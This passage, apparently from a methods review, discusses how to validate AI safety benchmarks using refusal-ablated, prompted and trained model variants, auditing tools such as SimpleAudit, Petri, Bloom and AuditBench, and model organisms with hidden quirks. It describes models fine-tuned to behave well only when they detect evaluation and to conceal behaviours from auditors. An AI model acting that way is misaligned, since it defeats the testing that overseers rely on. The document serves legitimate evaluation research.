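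| Personality prompts | General knowledge | Slightly over 3 points for the mixture of traits, none yet for low conscientiousness |

These margins come from the same data as the gaps, so they are useful for planning but cannot replace an equivalence test on the variants. Whether they are tight enough depends on the safety benchmark. With the slopes calculated earlier, an 8-point gap would shift scores by 1.9 points on the invented benchmark A and by 11.5 points on benchmark B.

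None of these capability checks required a model to use tools or carry out a long task. Tice and colleagues note that their models are too weak for such work. The losses found in long reasoning and instruction-following matter especially for agents, which must call tools in an exact format and keep track of a plan over many steps. No route to a matched variant yet has an established capability margin for a benchmark like AgentHarm, so its users would have to measure the capability gap themselves, preferably on harmless versions of its tasks.

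## Reading the benchmark's scores: what published validations found

Once the variants have passed the manipulation check and the capability test, the researcher runs the safety benchmark on all of them and calculates the disposition effect and the capability effect. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four possible patterns.

| Disposition effect | Capability effect | What the validator can say |
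|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The benchmark responds to the disposition, and capability differences of the tested size hardly affect it |
| Large | Large | The benchmark responds to both, so it is only safe to compare models of similar capability |
| Small | Large | The benchmark mostly measures capability, and a good score is not evidence of a good disposition |
| Small | Small | The benchmark hardly distinguishes these models |

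Benchmarks A and B in the crossed example are invented. A has the pattern in the first row, which a developer would hope for. B has the pattern in the third row, which means it measures capability even though it is called a safety benchmark.

A benchmark whose scores depend heavily on both capability and disposition is still useful for choosing between equally capable models. It is misleading for tracking a developer's models from year to year, because scores could improve as capability increases, without any change in disposition.

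Two small effects are harder to interpret. The benchmark may be too noisy, or it may be too easy, like the three HELM Safety datasets on which most models pass over 90% of items. It may also measure something that neither contrast changed. A privacy benchmark should give flattering and candid models the same score, so two small effects in that comparison would count in its favour.

As with the capability match, calling an effect small requires an equivalence test, not just a non-significant result. With only one matched pair, the capability effect is unknown, so a large disposition effect is equally consistent with either of the first two rows of the table.

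### SimpleAudit at three model sizes

Gautam and colleagues come closest to the crossed design, because their test models vary in both refusal and size. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is for organisations that must choose between models when no safety benchmark exists for their language or sector, such as a public agency in Norway. For each scenario, an auditor model plays the user over several turns, the target model replies, and a judge model grades the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. With N scenarios and a grade *s* for each, the score is

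Score = 100/(4N) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Higher scores indicate safer behavior. The validation used eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, so dropping from the best grade to the worst in one scenario lowers the score by 12.5 points.

Gautam and colleagues used Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters as targets, each in its ordinary, safety-trained form and in a version from which a third party had removed the refusal direction. They ran each combination of target, auditor and judge ten times, using only auditors and judges at least as large as the target.

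AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the benchmark's scores separate safe models from edited ones. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the safe model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the edited one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not distinguish the models, and 1 means every safe run scored higher than every edited run. With a 122-billion-parameter model as both auditor and judge, AUROC was 1.00 for the smallest and largest targets and 0.98 for the middle one, where one safe run scored unusually low.

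AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across the four combinations of auditor and judge that Gautam and colleagues considered reliable. They excluded the two smallest judges for missing too many serious failures. The worst judge gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had graded high or critical in severity.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show how many points apart the models are. It also rises when a benchmark gets longer, even if the disposition effect stays the same. Suppose the safe model scores 10 points higher on average and each model's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores are roughly normal, AUROC is about 0.76. Four times as many scenarios would halve the standard deviation and raise AUROC to 0.92. A validation should therefore report the difference in points as well.

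The reported intervals, such as 0.71 to 1.00 around the lowest value, come from resampling the ten runs, so they do not measure how much the result would change with other scenarios or other edited models.

### What the target's share of the variance includes

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether SimpleAudit's scores depend mainly on the target or on the auditor and judge models that test it. They used partial η², which divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained remainder. The target's share was about 0.52, the auditor's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. The shares can add up to more than 1 because each has its own denominator.

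The target's share covers everything that differs between the six models, including their size. When Gautam and colleagues analysed only the three safe models, whose intended difference is size, the target's share was 0.86, so size has a reliable effect on the score. This figure and the one for all six models come from different sets of scores, so comparing them does not show that size matters more than refusal. A pure capability test could also have a large target share, so this check cannot distinguish between the top three rows of the table.

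They also ran SimpleAudit on Borealis, a model family they were comparing with Google's Gemma 3 for use in Norwegian public services. The versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 4.6, 27.9, 42.3 and 43.7 on 36 scenarios. SimpleAudit therefore seems to have a large capability effect, at least below 12 billion parameters, as well as a large disposition effect. The larger Borealis models may instead have safer dispositions, which the scores alone cannot rule out.

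To test whether scores are repeatable, the researchers compared averages over fewer runs with the average over all ten. For safe targets, the typical distance fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and they concluded that ten runs are enough. But leaving out one of ten runs always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it. The nine-run figure would therefore be about a ninth of the one-run figure however noisy the runs were, so the drop is not evidence that ten runs are enough. If the runs are independent, a ten-run average typically lies about 2.8 points from the average of a very long series. That is accurate enough to separate safe models from edited ones, but not always enough to compare two ordinary models that are 5 points apart.

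The choice of auditor also affects whether the benchmark works. Stronger auditors put more pressure on the target, which lowers the safe models' scores and narrows their lead over the edited models, whose scores are already near the bottom. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, switching from a 35-billion-parameter auditor to the 122-billion-parameter one lowered AUROC for the smallest target from 0.97 to 0.89. With GPT-5 as auditor, the differences among the safe models almost disappeared. Gautam and colleagues recommend an auditor whose capability suits the models under comparison, and they treat the benchmark with a different auditor or judge as a new instrument that needs its own validation.

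### The capability match was an assumption

Gautam and colleagues describe each safe model and its edited counterpart as matched on capability, but they report no capability test of either. They took the edited models from a public collection, so the match depends on how carefully someone else made the edit.

In the studies described earlier, this kind of edit hardly changed most chat models' MMLU scores but lowered reasoning models' scores more on harder tests. These larger drops may be less relevant here because the Qwen targets answered without step-by-step reasoning. Still, an edited model that got slightly worse at Norwegian or at following a long conversation might give poor legal advice, which the judge could grade as unsafe. Since less capable models seem to score lower on SimpleAudit, damage from the edit would probably make the disposition effect look larger than it is.

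Differences in capability are unlikely to explain the whole gap in scores. An edit that leaves general knowledge nearly intact would have to damage conversational ability severely to push the scores of almost every run below those of the safe model. But unless the difference in capability is measured, nobody can say how many points of the gap come from refusal. Testing the six models on general knowledge, Norwegian comprehension and harmless versions of the eight scenarios would give a much better estimate.

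### Petri's 38 dimensions

The same paper also reports separate scores for many behaviours, so the effects of disposition and capability can be compared for each one. Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model explores how a target behaves and a judge rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions. It is meant for discovering problems rather than ranking models. Gautam and colleagues ran it on the same scenarios and targets. They then compared the safe 9-billion-parameter model with the edited one (the safety contrast), and the safe 4-billion-parameter model with the safe 35-billion-parameter one (the size contrast). They counted a dimension as responding to a contrast if its rating changed by at least 0.5 points and the change was statistically significant.

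| Responds to refusal removal | Responds to size | Dimensions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4 | Cooperation with human misuse |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Concerning behaviour |
| No | Yes | 4 | Unprompted bizarre behaviour, realism of the scenario |
| No | No | 24 | Needless refusal, humour |

All four patterns therefore occur within one tool, with the same targets and judge. Averaging all 38 dimensions would mix safety with capability and dilute both with ratings that never change.

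The missing capability test matters less for the cooperation-with-misuse rating. That rating changed clearly after refusal removal but differed by less than half a point between the small and large safe models. Even if refusal removal had reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's ability by as much as the gap between those two models, the loss would probably explain little of the change. This assumes that refusal removal damages the same abilities that a smaller model lacks, which may not be true.

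The two models may also differ less than their parameter counts suggest. The 35-billion-parameter model is a *mixture of experts* that uses only about 3.5 billion parameters for each token, while the 4-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters. Gautam and colleagues did not measure the difference in capability between the two, so some dimensions may seem independent of capability only because that difference was small.

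The rating for bizarre behaviour shows why the target's share of the variance can't establish validity. That share was between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as SimpleAudit's, and the auditor and judge accounted for very little. But the rating did not consistently separate safe from edited models. AUROC was 0.83 for the smallest target, 0.39 for the middle one and 0.54 for the largest. The ratings differed mainly because of model size.

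The general rating for concerning behaviour had a much larger disposition effect. It changed by more than 3.5 points after refusal removal, and AUROC was at least 0.99 for every target and every reliable combination of auditor and judge. The rating also varied with model size, so it is not a safe way to compare a small model with a large one. The target's share of the variance was 0.81 among safe models but only 0.20 when the analysis included the edited ones, which is puzzling because such clean separation between the two groups should increase that share. Gautam and colleagues note that Petri's variance figures differ from SimpleAudit's and decline to speculate why.

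Most of the 24 unresponsive dimensions had little chance to change, because the judge never detected 13 of the behaviours and detected another eight in fewer than 5% of transcripts. The other three appeared regularly but changed little. One of these was needless refusal, which should fall when a model loses its tendency to refuse, but the scenarios may have contained too few harmless requests to show a difference. For these dimensions, the lack of change reflects the eight scenarios more than the rating scale.

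### Bloom's ten prompted quirks

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did a similar validation of Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, using prompts to produce ten different dispositions. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom invents scenarios that might bring it out, holds the conversations and rates each from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations rated 7 or higher.

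Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 each of ten quirks. For each quirk, they had Bloom hold 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and repeated the experiment three times. They hid the system prompt from both the model playing the user and the judge.

Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the model promoted itself about as often without the prompt as with it, so the equal scores don't show that Bloom can't detect self-promotion.

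The nine successes need as much scrutiny as the failure because each prompted model took only the test for its own quirk. The results therefore fill only the diagonal of the matrix described earlier. The off-diagonal results would show whether, for example, a model that flatters also scores high on the test for emotional bonding. Without them, a judge that rated any odd or insistent answer highly could produce much the same pattern. The comparison model also had no system prompt, not even a neutral one.

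Some separate evidence suggests that the judge recognises the intended behaviours. On 40 transcripts that the researchers had labelled by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude models' mistakes, which may partly explain why Opus 4.1 did better as a judge than other companies' models.

A working test can become insensitive when a different model plays the user. In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues changed that model but kept the scenarios and the judge the same. One quirk made the target increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. With most of the user models, the quirky and ordinary versions scored about 6 points apart, but with GPT-5 the gap was only about 1 point. The target had the same instructions each time, so the smaller gap came from the way GPT-5 conducted the conversations.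 Validators should try a second model as the user before concluding that a conversational benchmark can't detect a disposition.

### When the capability effect averages to zero

Tice and colleagues' validation of their two-option questions reveals a problem with averaging. GPT-5.2 almost always answered as instructed, whether it was told to play an aligned or a misaligned role. The weights were the same in both roles, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the change in its answers. The result shows that the answer key agrees with a strong model's idea of misalignment, but it doesn't show that a model would act the way it answers.

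Suppose a validator also varies capability by adding a model too weak to understand the questions. That model would choose the misaligned action half the time, whatever its instructions. The percentages below are rounded, and the weak model's are hypothetical.

| Model | Told to be aligned | Told to be misaligned | Disposition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 99 | 98 |

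Greater capability lowers the aligned version's score by 49 points and raises the misaligned version's by 49. The benchmark can't measure the weak model's disposition at all, even though its averages seem ideal, with a capability effect of zero and a disposition effect of 49 points. For questions of this kind, the validator should report the capability effect separately for each disposition and treat a score near 50% as a sign that the model may not have understood the questions.

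This is less of a concern for Tice and colleagues' own models, which are fairly weak, because the questions detected the misalignment caused by fine-tuning those models on harmful advice. The questions may still miss a smaller change.

### A rubric for emotional support

Some prompted variants test whether a benchmark ranks several ways of responding in the expected order, not just whether a score goes up or down. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a rubric for conversations with people who need emotional support. The rubric covers nine behaviours, such as naming a person's feelings accurately and not rushing to give advice. The researchers used prompts to make one model respond in five different ways, then compared the rubric's ordering of the five with the order theory would predict.

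The rubric's scores matched 13 of 16 predictions. If each prediction were a coin toss, 13 or more would come true only about 1% of the time. But the predictions are not independent, because several concern the same variants, and the researchers did not register them before collecting the data. All three failed predictions involved the variant that only refused to help. This may be because part of the rubric rewards a model that refuses everything, since such a model also gives no unwanted advice. If so, the rubric has the same weakness as a harmful-task benchmark that gives a high score to an agent unable to finish the task.

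In the same paper, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale for restraint in giving advice. Its average over all nine behaviours was only 0.32 points lower, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed most of the difference. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen and reflect unless the person asked for advice, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points. The same instruction raised GPT-4.1's score by only 0.75 points, since that model already tended to listen.

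GPT-5's weights were the same with both prompts, so the low score came from what it tended to do rather than from an inability to hold back. The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. It was 3.46 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.67 with GPT-5.4 and 1.50 with GLM-5. The instruction also nearly restated what the rubric rewards, so the result shows that the rubric can detect obedience to that instruction but is weaker evidence that it can detect subtler differences in tact.

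### Trained variants on 53 evaluations

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported results that can help validate benchmarks, though that was not their aim. They compared a model rewarded for 15 beneficial traits with a baseline that had the same amount of reinforcement learning. The trait-trained model passed a basic manipulation check. On new conversations from the same generator as the training data, it averaged 0.607, against 0.406 for the baseline, and it improved on all seven traits tested.

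The researchers then ran 53 public and internal evaluations that other people had designed or that served other purposes. These evaluations cover deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and other topics.

| Result for the trait-trained model | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 30 |
| Better, but not significantly | 14 |
| No better, but not significantly worse | 6 |
| Significantly worse | 3 |

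The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. All 53 comparisons involve the same two models, so an accident of training could have affected many of them. Separate training runs make that less likely. A model that learned the traits only from health conversations did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points.

One change in training improved most of the alignment evaluations, even though the average rank correlation between them was only 0.107 among OpenAI's released models from o3 to GPT-5.5. Noise and other differences between the released models could hide a shared influence on the scores, or the evaluations may measure distinct traits that the training happened to improve together. Deciding between these explanations would require training the 15 traits separately.

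The 20 evaluations without a significant change should not all be judged the same way. An evaluation may be insensitive to a disposition it claims to measure, it may measure something outside the 15 traits, or it may have little room for improvement. In the published AgentHarm results, for example, both models seem to score above 0.95 out of 1, so AgentHarm could hardly have shown a large gain whether or not it is valid.

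Noise can also hide a change. The health-only model scored 3.7 points higher than the baseline on a test of general misalignment, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.27). It also scored 4.3 points higher on a set of alignment questions, and that difference was significant. The gains are almost the same, so the difference in significance comes mostly from how precisely each test measured them. The p-value for the misalignment test implies a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 10 points. That result can't show that the test is insensitive, and a longer version might well detect the change.

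The three significant losses are more informative because they are less likely to be noise. They could come from a side effect of the training, or from a scoring rule that penalises one of the traits. For instance, a model that has learned to state its uncertainty would lose points on a test that rewards confident answers. Reading the transcripts should show which explanation is right. If the model behaved well and still lost points, the evaluation is at fault.

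The gains need checking too, since some may come from capability. On the health evaluations, the trait-trained model improved most in factual accuracy, avoiding errors, and giving clinically appropriate guidance. It could have become more careful with the knowledge it already had, or better at answering medical questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the training did not impair instruction-following, but that doesn't show which of these happened. A test of medical knowledge with no reward for caution would help.

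The training conversations alone do not seem to account for the gains. A third model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Comparing these two models directly would be a stronger test than comparing each with the baseline.

### Harder contrasts and a fuller design

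Many of these validations used extreme contrasts, which are easy to detect, while people choosing between released models face much smaller differences. In Gautam and colleagues' comparison of candidate models for Norwegian public services, the 27-billion-parameter versions of Borealis and Gemma 3 averaged 43.7 and 37.6, and each model's runs had a standard deviation of about 5. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, a single run of each would put Borealis ahead about 81% of the time, compared with about 66% for the 1-billion-parameter versions.

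Averaging several runs makes the order more certain, but it does not show that the gap reflects a difference in disposition. A graded family of variants would test small differences better. A researcher could suppress only part of the refusal signal, use an independent check to find versions that refuse 95%, 90% and 80% of harmful requests, and see when the benchmark stops ranking them correctly. If it can't distinguish 95% from 80%, its users should give little weight to a gap between two well-behaved commercial models.

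In addition, none of the five studies combines trained or edited variants, a tested capability match, a capability contrast and established benchmarks. Gautam and colleagues cross refusal with model size, but they assume the capability match and test two auditing tools rather than standard safety benchmarks. Jagadeesh and colleagues use trained variants and many established evaluations, but their main comparison has only one level of capability. The other three rely at least partly on prompts and test instruments of their own.

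Much of the material for such a study is already public. A researcher could take the six Qwen models, add a control edit at each size and test all nine models for capability, including on harmless agent tasks. Running AgentHarm, HarmBench and OR-Bench on all nine would then give a disposition effect and a capability effect for each benchmark. OR-Bench would help check the other two, because removing refusal should improve its score and worsen theirs. If all three scores got worse, the edit would probably have damaged something besides refusal.

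## Whether a result carries over to models that were not built for the test

Suppose AgentHarm clearly separates the ordinary Qwen models from copies edited to remove the refusal direction. Its users want to compare models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, which nobody has edited in this way. To rely on the validation, they have to infer that a benchmark that separates variants built for the test will also separate ordinary models that differ in the same disposition.

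A result carries over to ordinary models only if the built disposition resembles one that arises in normal training. For instance, a model fine-tuned on flattering transcripts may praise every question, while a model that learned flattery from users' ratings may show it only by backing down when someone disagrees. A benchmark could detect the praise and miss the backing down. The benchmark also has to respond to the disposition itself rather than to traces of how researchers put it there, such as leaked training text or general damage to the model, which an ordinary model would not have.

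### AuditBench's results by training method

The AuditBench variants show how much such traces can matter. An automated investigator, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a variant until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each variant with each of 13 sets of tools. Averaged across the tool sets, its success rate was 51.3% on document-trained variants with supervised training against confession and 22.2% on demonstration-trained variants with KTO.

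One reason for the gap may be that the document-trained variants learned from plain documents, so continuing plain text probably leads them to reproduce what they learned. In the most successful tool, a helper model writes the openings of many ordinary texts, and the variant continues them outside the chat format. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained variants with supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% on those with KTO. On demonstration-trained variants with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

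Some variants give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with them. Another tool made the variants write the user's side of a conversation, and they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator used this clue to find the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained variant and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both of which had supervised training against confession. The clue came from the training data, so a model that had come to favour Anthropic's staff in some other way might never invent such users.

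The investigator must discover an unknown behaviour, whereas a benchmark tests for a known one, so these rates do not show how much a benchmark's scores would vary. The variants also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who had tested the text-continuation tool only on document-trained variants would have greatly overrated it. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of training because nobody knows which kind produces variants most like future models. They add that behaviours which emerge in ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model, and harder to find, than those in their variants.

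### One quirk, seven training methods

*The Model Organism Lottery* removes much of the doubt about strength by making the variants show each quirk about equally often. The version of the paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML has 54 variants, and the current version has 61. Each variant is built from one of two small models, OLMo2-1B or Gemma-3-1B, and has one of three harmless quirks, which concern cakes, Italian food and submarines.

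Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model, using synthetic documents, transcripts or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated* DPO, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's development with some of the original data changed to favour the quirk. This method is the closest to how an ordinary model might acquire a quirk.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the variants of each quirk matched. On 435 prompts about the relevant subject, the OLMo variants gave false cake facts in roughly 30% of answers, favoured Italian food in about 12% and mentioned submarines in about 77%. Nearly all the variants came within 6 percentage points of the integrated variant. On unrelated prompts, the variants used in the main results showed the quirks in at most 1% of answers.

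The researchers then looked for the quirks with tools that examine a model's internal activity. One is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. A second model, given these descriptions, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time for the integrated variants. The other methods of building variants had no stable ranking. A method that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find, and the order sometimes changed with the starting model.

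Several obvious explanations explain only part of this spread. Three runs of the cake variants with the training data in different orders gave similar results, so chance in training is probably not the main cause. However, the cake quirk was hard to find in most variants, which left little room for the results to vary. Unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The source of the data did matter, since submarine variants trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than equally strong ones trained on existing data. The researchers have not identified which features of the data are responsible.

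*The Model Organism Lottery* also reports results for 96 *students*, models trained on the answers of a teacher that was either a trained variant or a prompted model. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits through patterns unrelated to the content. Students of the trained variants showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the oracle method identified the quirks only 16.3% of the time, and only 5.6% of the time in students of DPO-trained teachers. The paper suggests that the original training data had an unnatural style, which left traces in the teachers that the students did not inherit.

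This applies most directly to benchmarks that inspect a model's internal workings. The tools for doing so also worked best when they could compare a variant with the model it came from, and many released models have no suitable model for comparison. Benchmarks that score answers are less affected, because the researchers matched the variants on their answers. But matching on some answers does not guarantee a match on others. OLMo variants trained on documents about submarines mentioned them about as often as the other variants did when the subject was military, yet another model could often identify the quirk from answers to unrelated prompts alone. The researchers left these variants out of the main results. Validators should therefore compare how strongly variants show the quirk in situations like those in the benchmark.

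### Kinds of model organism and their counterparts in biology

Researchers disagree about what a model organism can show, partly because they build model organisms for different purposes. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed ones.

| Kind | Purpose | Example | Use in validating a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make a safety problem as hard as possible | A model that hides an ability until it sees a password | Testing a claim that the benchmark detects concealed behaviour |
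| Natural | Show how a failure could arise in realistic training | Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | Testing whether results carry over to ordinary models |
| Constructed | Create the feared property directly and study it | A model trained to scheme | Testing for dispositions that ordinary training rarely produces |

The first and third kinds are easy to confuse, as a commenter on the post objected, because researchers directly train the desired property into both. The reply in the discussion was that a worst-case organism must be harder to handle than the real problem but can be unrealistic, while a constructed one must behave like the real problem but need not be difficult.

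The post lists AuditBench under worst-case organisms. AuditBench's variants resist direct questions, but the text-continuation tool exposed most of the document-trained ones, so an organism that is the worst case for one method can be an easy case for another. Another commenter argued that model organisms can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out. By that argument, a benchmark that misses a single well-checked variant fails to detect at least one form of the disposition, and one that separates a dozen variants may still miss other forms.

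Biology has a similar distinction. A *model organism* in the original sense is an ordinary species, such as the laboratory mouse, that biologists study closely because it is convenient and shares much of its development with other species. A *knockout* is an animal that lacks one gene, which lets biologists learn what the gene normally does. A *disease model* is a strain that develops something like a human illness. The AuditBench variants most resemble disease models, while a chat model trained normally but without refusal training resembles a knockout.

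Disease models can mislead because the same symptoms may have different causes. Mouse cancers often develop in young, healthy animals, while many human cancers develop in old people with weaker immune systems, so a treatment that cures the mice may fail in people. Similarly, a sycophancy benchmark validated only on planted flattery may fail to detect sycophancy that arises in ordinary training. AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can rerun something close to the process that produces ordinary models and change one part of it.

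Natural knockout variants therefore suit benchmark validation best. A researcher could give two copies of a base model the same post-training, but replace the refusal examples in one with neutral examples to keep the amount of training equal. The two copies would then differ in a way that models from different developers might. OpenAI's model with 5% of its reinforcement-learning data devoted to beneficial traits is close to this design. However, the researcher cannot choose how large the difference will be. For rare dispositions such as scheming, leaving something out of normal training may produce no difference, in which case a constructed variant is the only practical choice.

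### Models that behave well only under test

Whatever the variants, a model might behave well on the benchmark and badly everywhere else. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this worry into a theorem. Write *θ* for a full description of how a model would act in every situation, and *z* for anything the model can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. The theorem has three assumptions:

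1. The tester sees behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on *z*.
3. Two different descriptions, *θ* and *θ′*, agree on everything in the tested set and disagree somewhere outside it.

Every possible test record then has the same probability under both descriptions, so no scoring rule can distinguish a model that fits *θ* from one that fits *θ′*. The proof depends mostly on the third assumption. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt clearly signals an evaluation and to act differently when the signal is absent. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and accepts that tests can still find failures and measure behaviour within the range they cover.

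The theorem is a serious objection to reading a released model's good score as proof of a good disposition, but a weaker one to validating the benchmark with built variants, because the builder starts out knowing things that the tester of a released model doesn't. If two variants get different scores, the third assumption is false for that pair. If they get the same score but an independent check shows they differ, the validator has found an actual case of the problem and knows which variant the benchmark misjudged.

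However, the builder only knows what went into the training, and the resulting disposition may differ. For example, the model pretrained on misalignment text became better behaved than the baseline. The manipulation check is also a finite test, so the theorem applies to it too. Finally, variants that misbehave openly don't show how the benchmark would score a model that misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test.

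A validator can build that model as well. They could train a variant to behave well on prompts in the benchmark's style and badly on requests written the way real users write them. If an independent check on realistic requests finds the bad behaviour but the benchmark gives a safe score, the benchmark is known to miss this kind of model. The result does not show how many released models behave this way.

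Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how far behaviour under test and in use can diverge:

V ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of action. *I* is the information, in nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), that the model's observations carry about whether it is in test or in use, when both are equally likely beforehand. If the clues amount to a hint that is right 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02, and the rate of harmful actions can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the hint is right 75% of the time, the limit rises to about 51 points. With a perfect hint, the limit exceeds 100 points and so places no constraint on the difference.

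A benchmark developer can roughly estimate *I* by training a classifier to sort benchmark prompts from real requests. If the classifier succeeds easily, that is a warning sign, but failure is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the model under test may detect clues that the classifier misses.

### Safety scores and harm after reinforcement learning

People may also use a good safety score to predict how a model will behave after further training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested this on 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama and Yi families. They took both the models and their safety scores from *Safetywashing*.

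The researchers trained each model with GRPO in three settings: a therapy chatbot, general advice about risky actions, and political questions. A language model played the users and rewarded answers that would satisfy them. Half of the simulated users were easy to exploit. Some, for instance, wanted a reason to start smoking. A model could earn a high reward by encouraging them, but a kind and careful answer could also score well. A separate judge rated how harmful the answers were. The main result for each model is the largest gap during training between the harm ratings for exploitable users and those for the other users.

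The table shows rank correlations between that gap and what was known about the models beforehand. A higher safety score means a safer model, so a benchmark that predicts harm should correlate negatively with the gap. Bold marks significant results.

| Measured before training | Therapy | Risky actions | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | **−0.63** | **+0.90** | **+0.76** |
| Model size | **−0.84** | **+0.81** | **+0.72** |
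| Sycophancy | +0.31 | **−0.87** | −0.57 |
| Discrim-Eval | **−0.64** | +0.57 | **+0.65** |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| MACHIAVELLI | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

Discrim-Eval was also significantly correlated with harm in the therapy setting, but the correlation had the opposite sign in the other two settings, so it cannot serve as a general warning. Three further benchmarks, BBQ, CrowS-Pairs (a test of social stereotypes) and a calibration measure, did not significantly predict harm. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that most safety benchmarks do not predict this kind of harm, and that sycophancy does so only where a model has to work out what the user wants to hear.

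Even the sycophancy result is uncertain, because capability predicted harm in the risky-action setting slightly better than sycophancy did. How much sycophancy adds to the prediction depends on how strongly it correlates with capability among these 11 models. If that correlation is −0.67, as it was across the chat models in *Safetywashing*, sycophancy would still correlate with harm at about −0.8 after adjusting for capability. If it is −0.9, the adjusted correlation would be only about −0.3. The null results are weak evidence too, because with 11 models a correlation has to reach about 0.62 to be significant. The models are also small and several generations old.

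The study's most useful comparison for matched variants is a small one at the end, between the base and chat versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Qwen1.5. After reinforcement learning in the therapy setting, the base versions treated exploitable users about as badly as the smallest chat models did, while the chat versions showed little or no such harm. Both versions of each model were the same size, so the difference evidently came from the developers' post-training.

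A model's ordinary behaviour before the reinforcement learning did not predict how well it would resist that training. The Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap. The 4-billion-parameter model later became more harmful than the two smallest models, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed much safer.

A benchmark could accurately measure how much a model flatters now and still fail to predict what a new reward will teach it, so these results do not show that the benchmarks are invalid. They do mean that validating a benchmark on matched variants is not enough to establish that it predicts the effects of later training. A company that fine-tunes a model after reading its safety score needs to test the model again.

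The effect of model size also depended on context. Larger models did less harm as therapists but more harm when giving general advice. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the advice models that they were therapists, the link between size and harm disappeared. The relationship came close to the one in the therapy setting only after they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in how the two kinds of user wrote. Two models that seem to share a disposition on one kind of prompt may therefore differ on another, whether or not they were built for the test.

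### Safeguards for claims about ordinary models

The first safeguard is to produce the disposition in several unrelated ways. *Three types of model organism* argues that if independent ways of building a model lead to the same behaviour, researchers can be more confident that a real model with that property would behave the same way. For sycophancy, one set of variants might learn from transcripts, another from DPO and a third from documents. Students of the DPO variants could form a fourth set, and training them requires no access to a developer's full training process.

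Stronger variants will usually produce larger differences in score, so the validator should match strength across methods or allow for it. One way is to divide each difference in benchmark score by the change that the independent check found. Suppose, as an invented example, that four methods give 6, 5, 7 and 6 benchmark points for every 10 points of flattery on the check. If the methods are like random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth method is

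*x̄* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *x̄* is the mean, *s* the standard deviation, *k* the number of methods, and *t* is 3.18 for four methods. The interval runs from 3.1 to 8.9 points, so a fifth method would probably give a clear difference as well. If the last method had given 1 point instead of 6, the interval would run from −4.6 to 14.1, and the validator could not even predict the direction.

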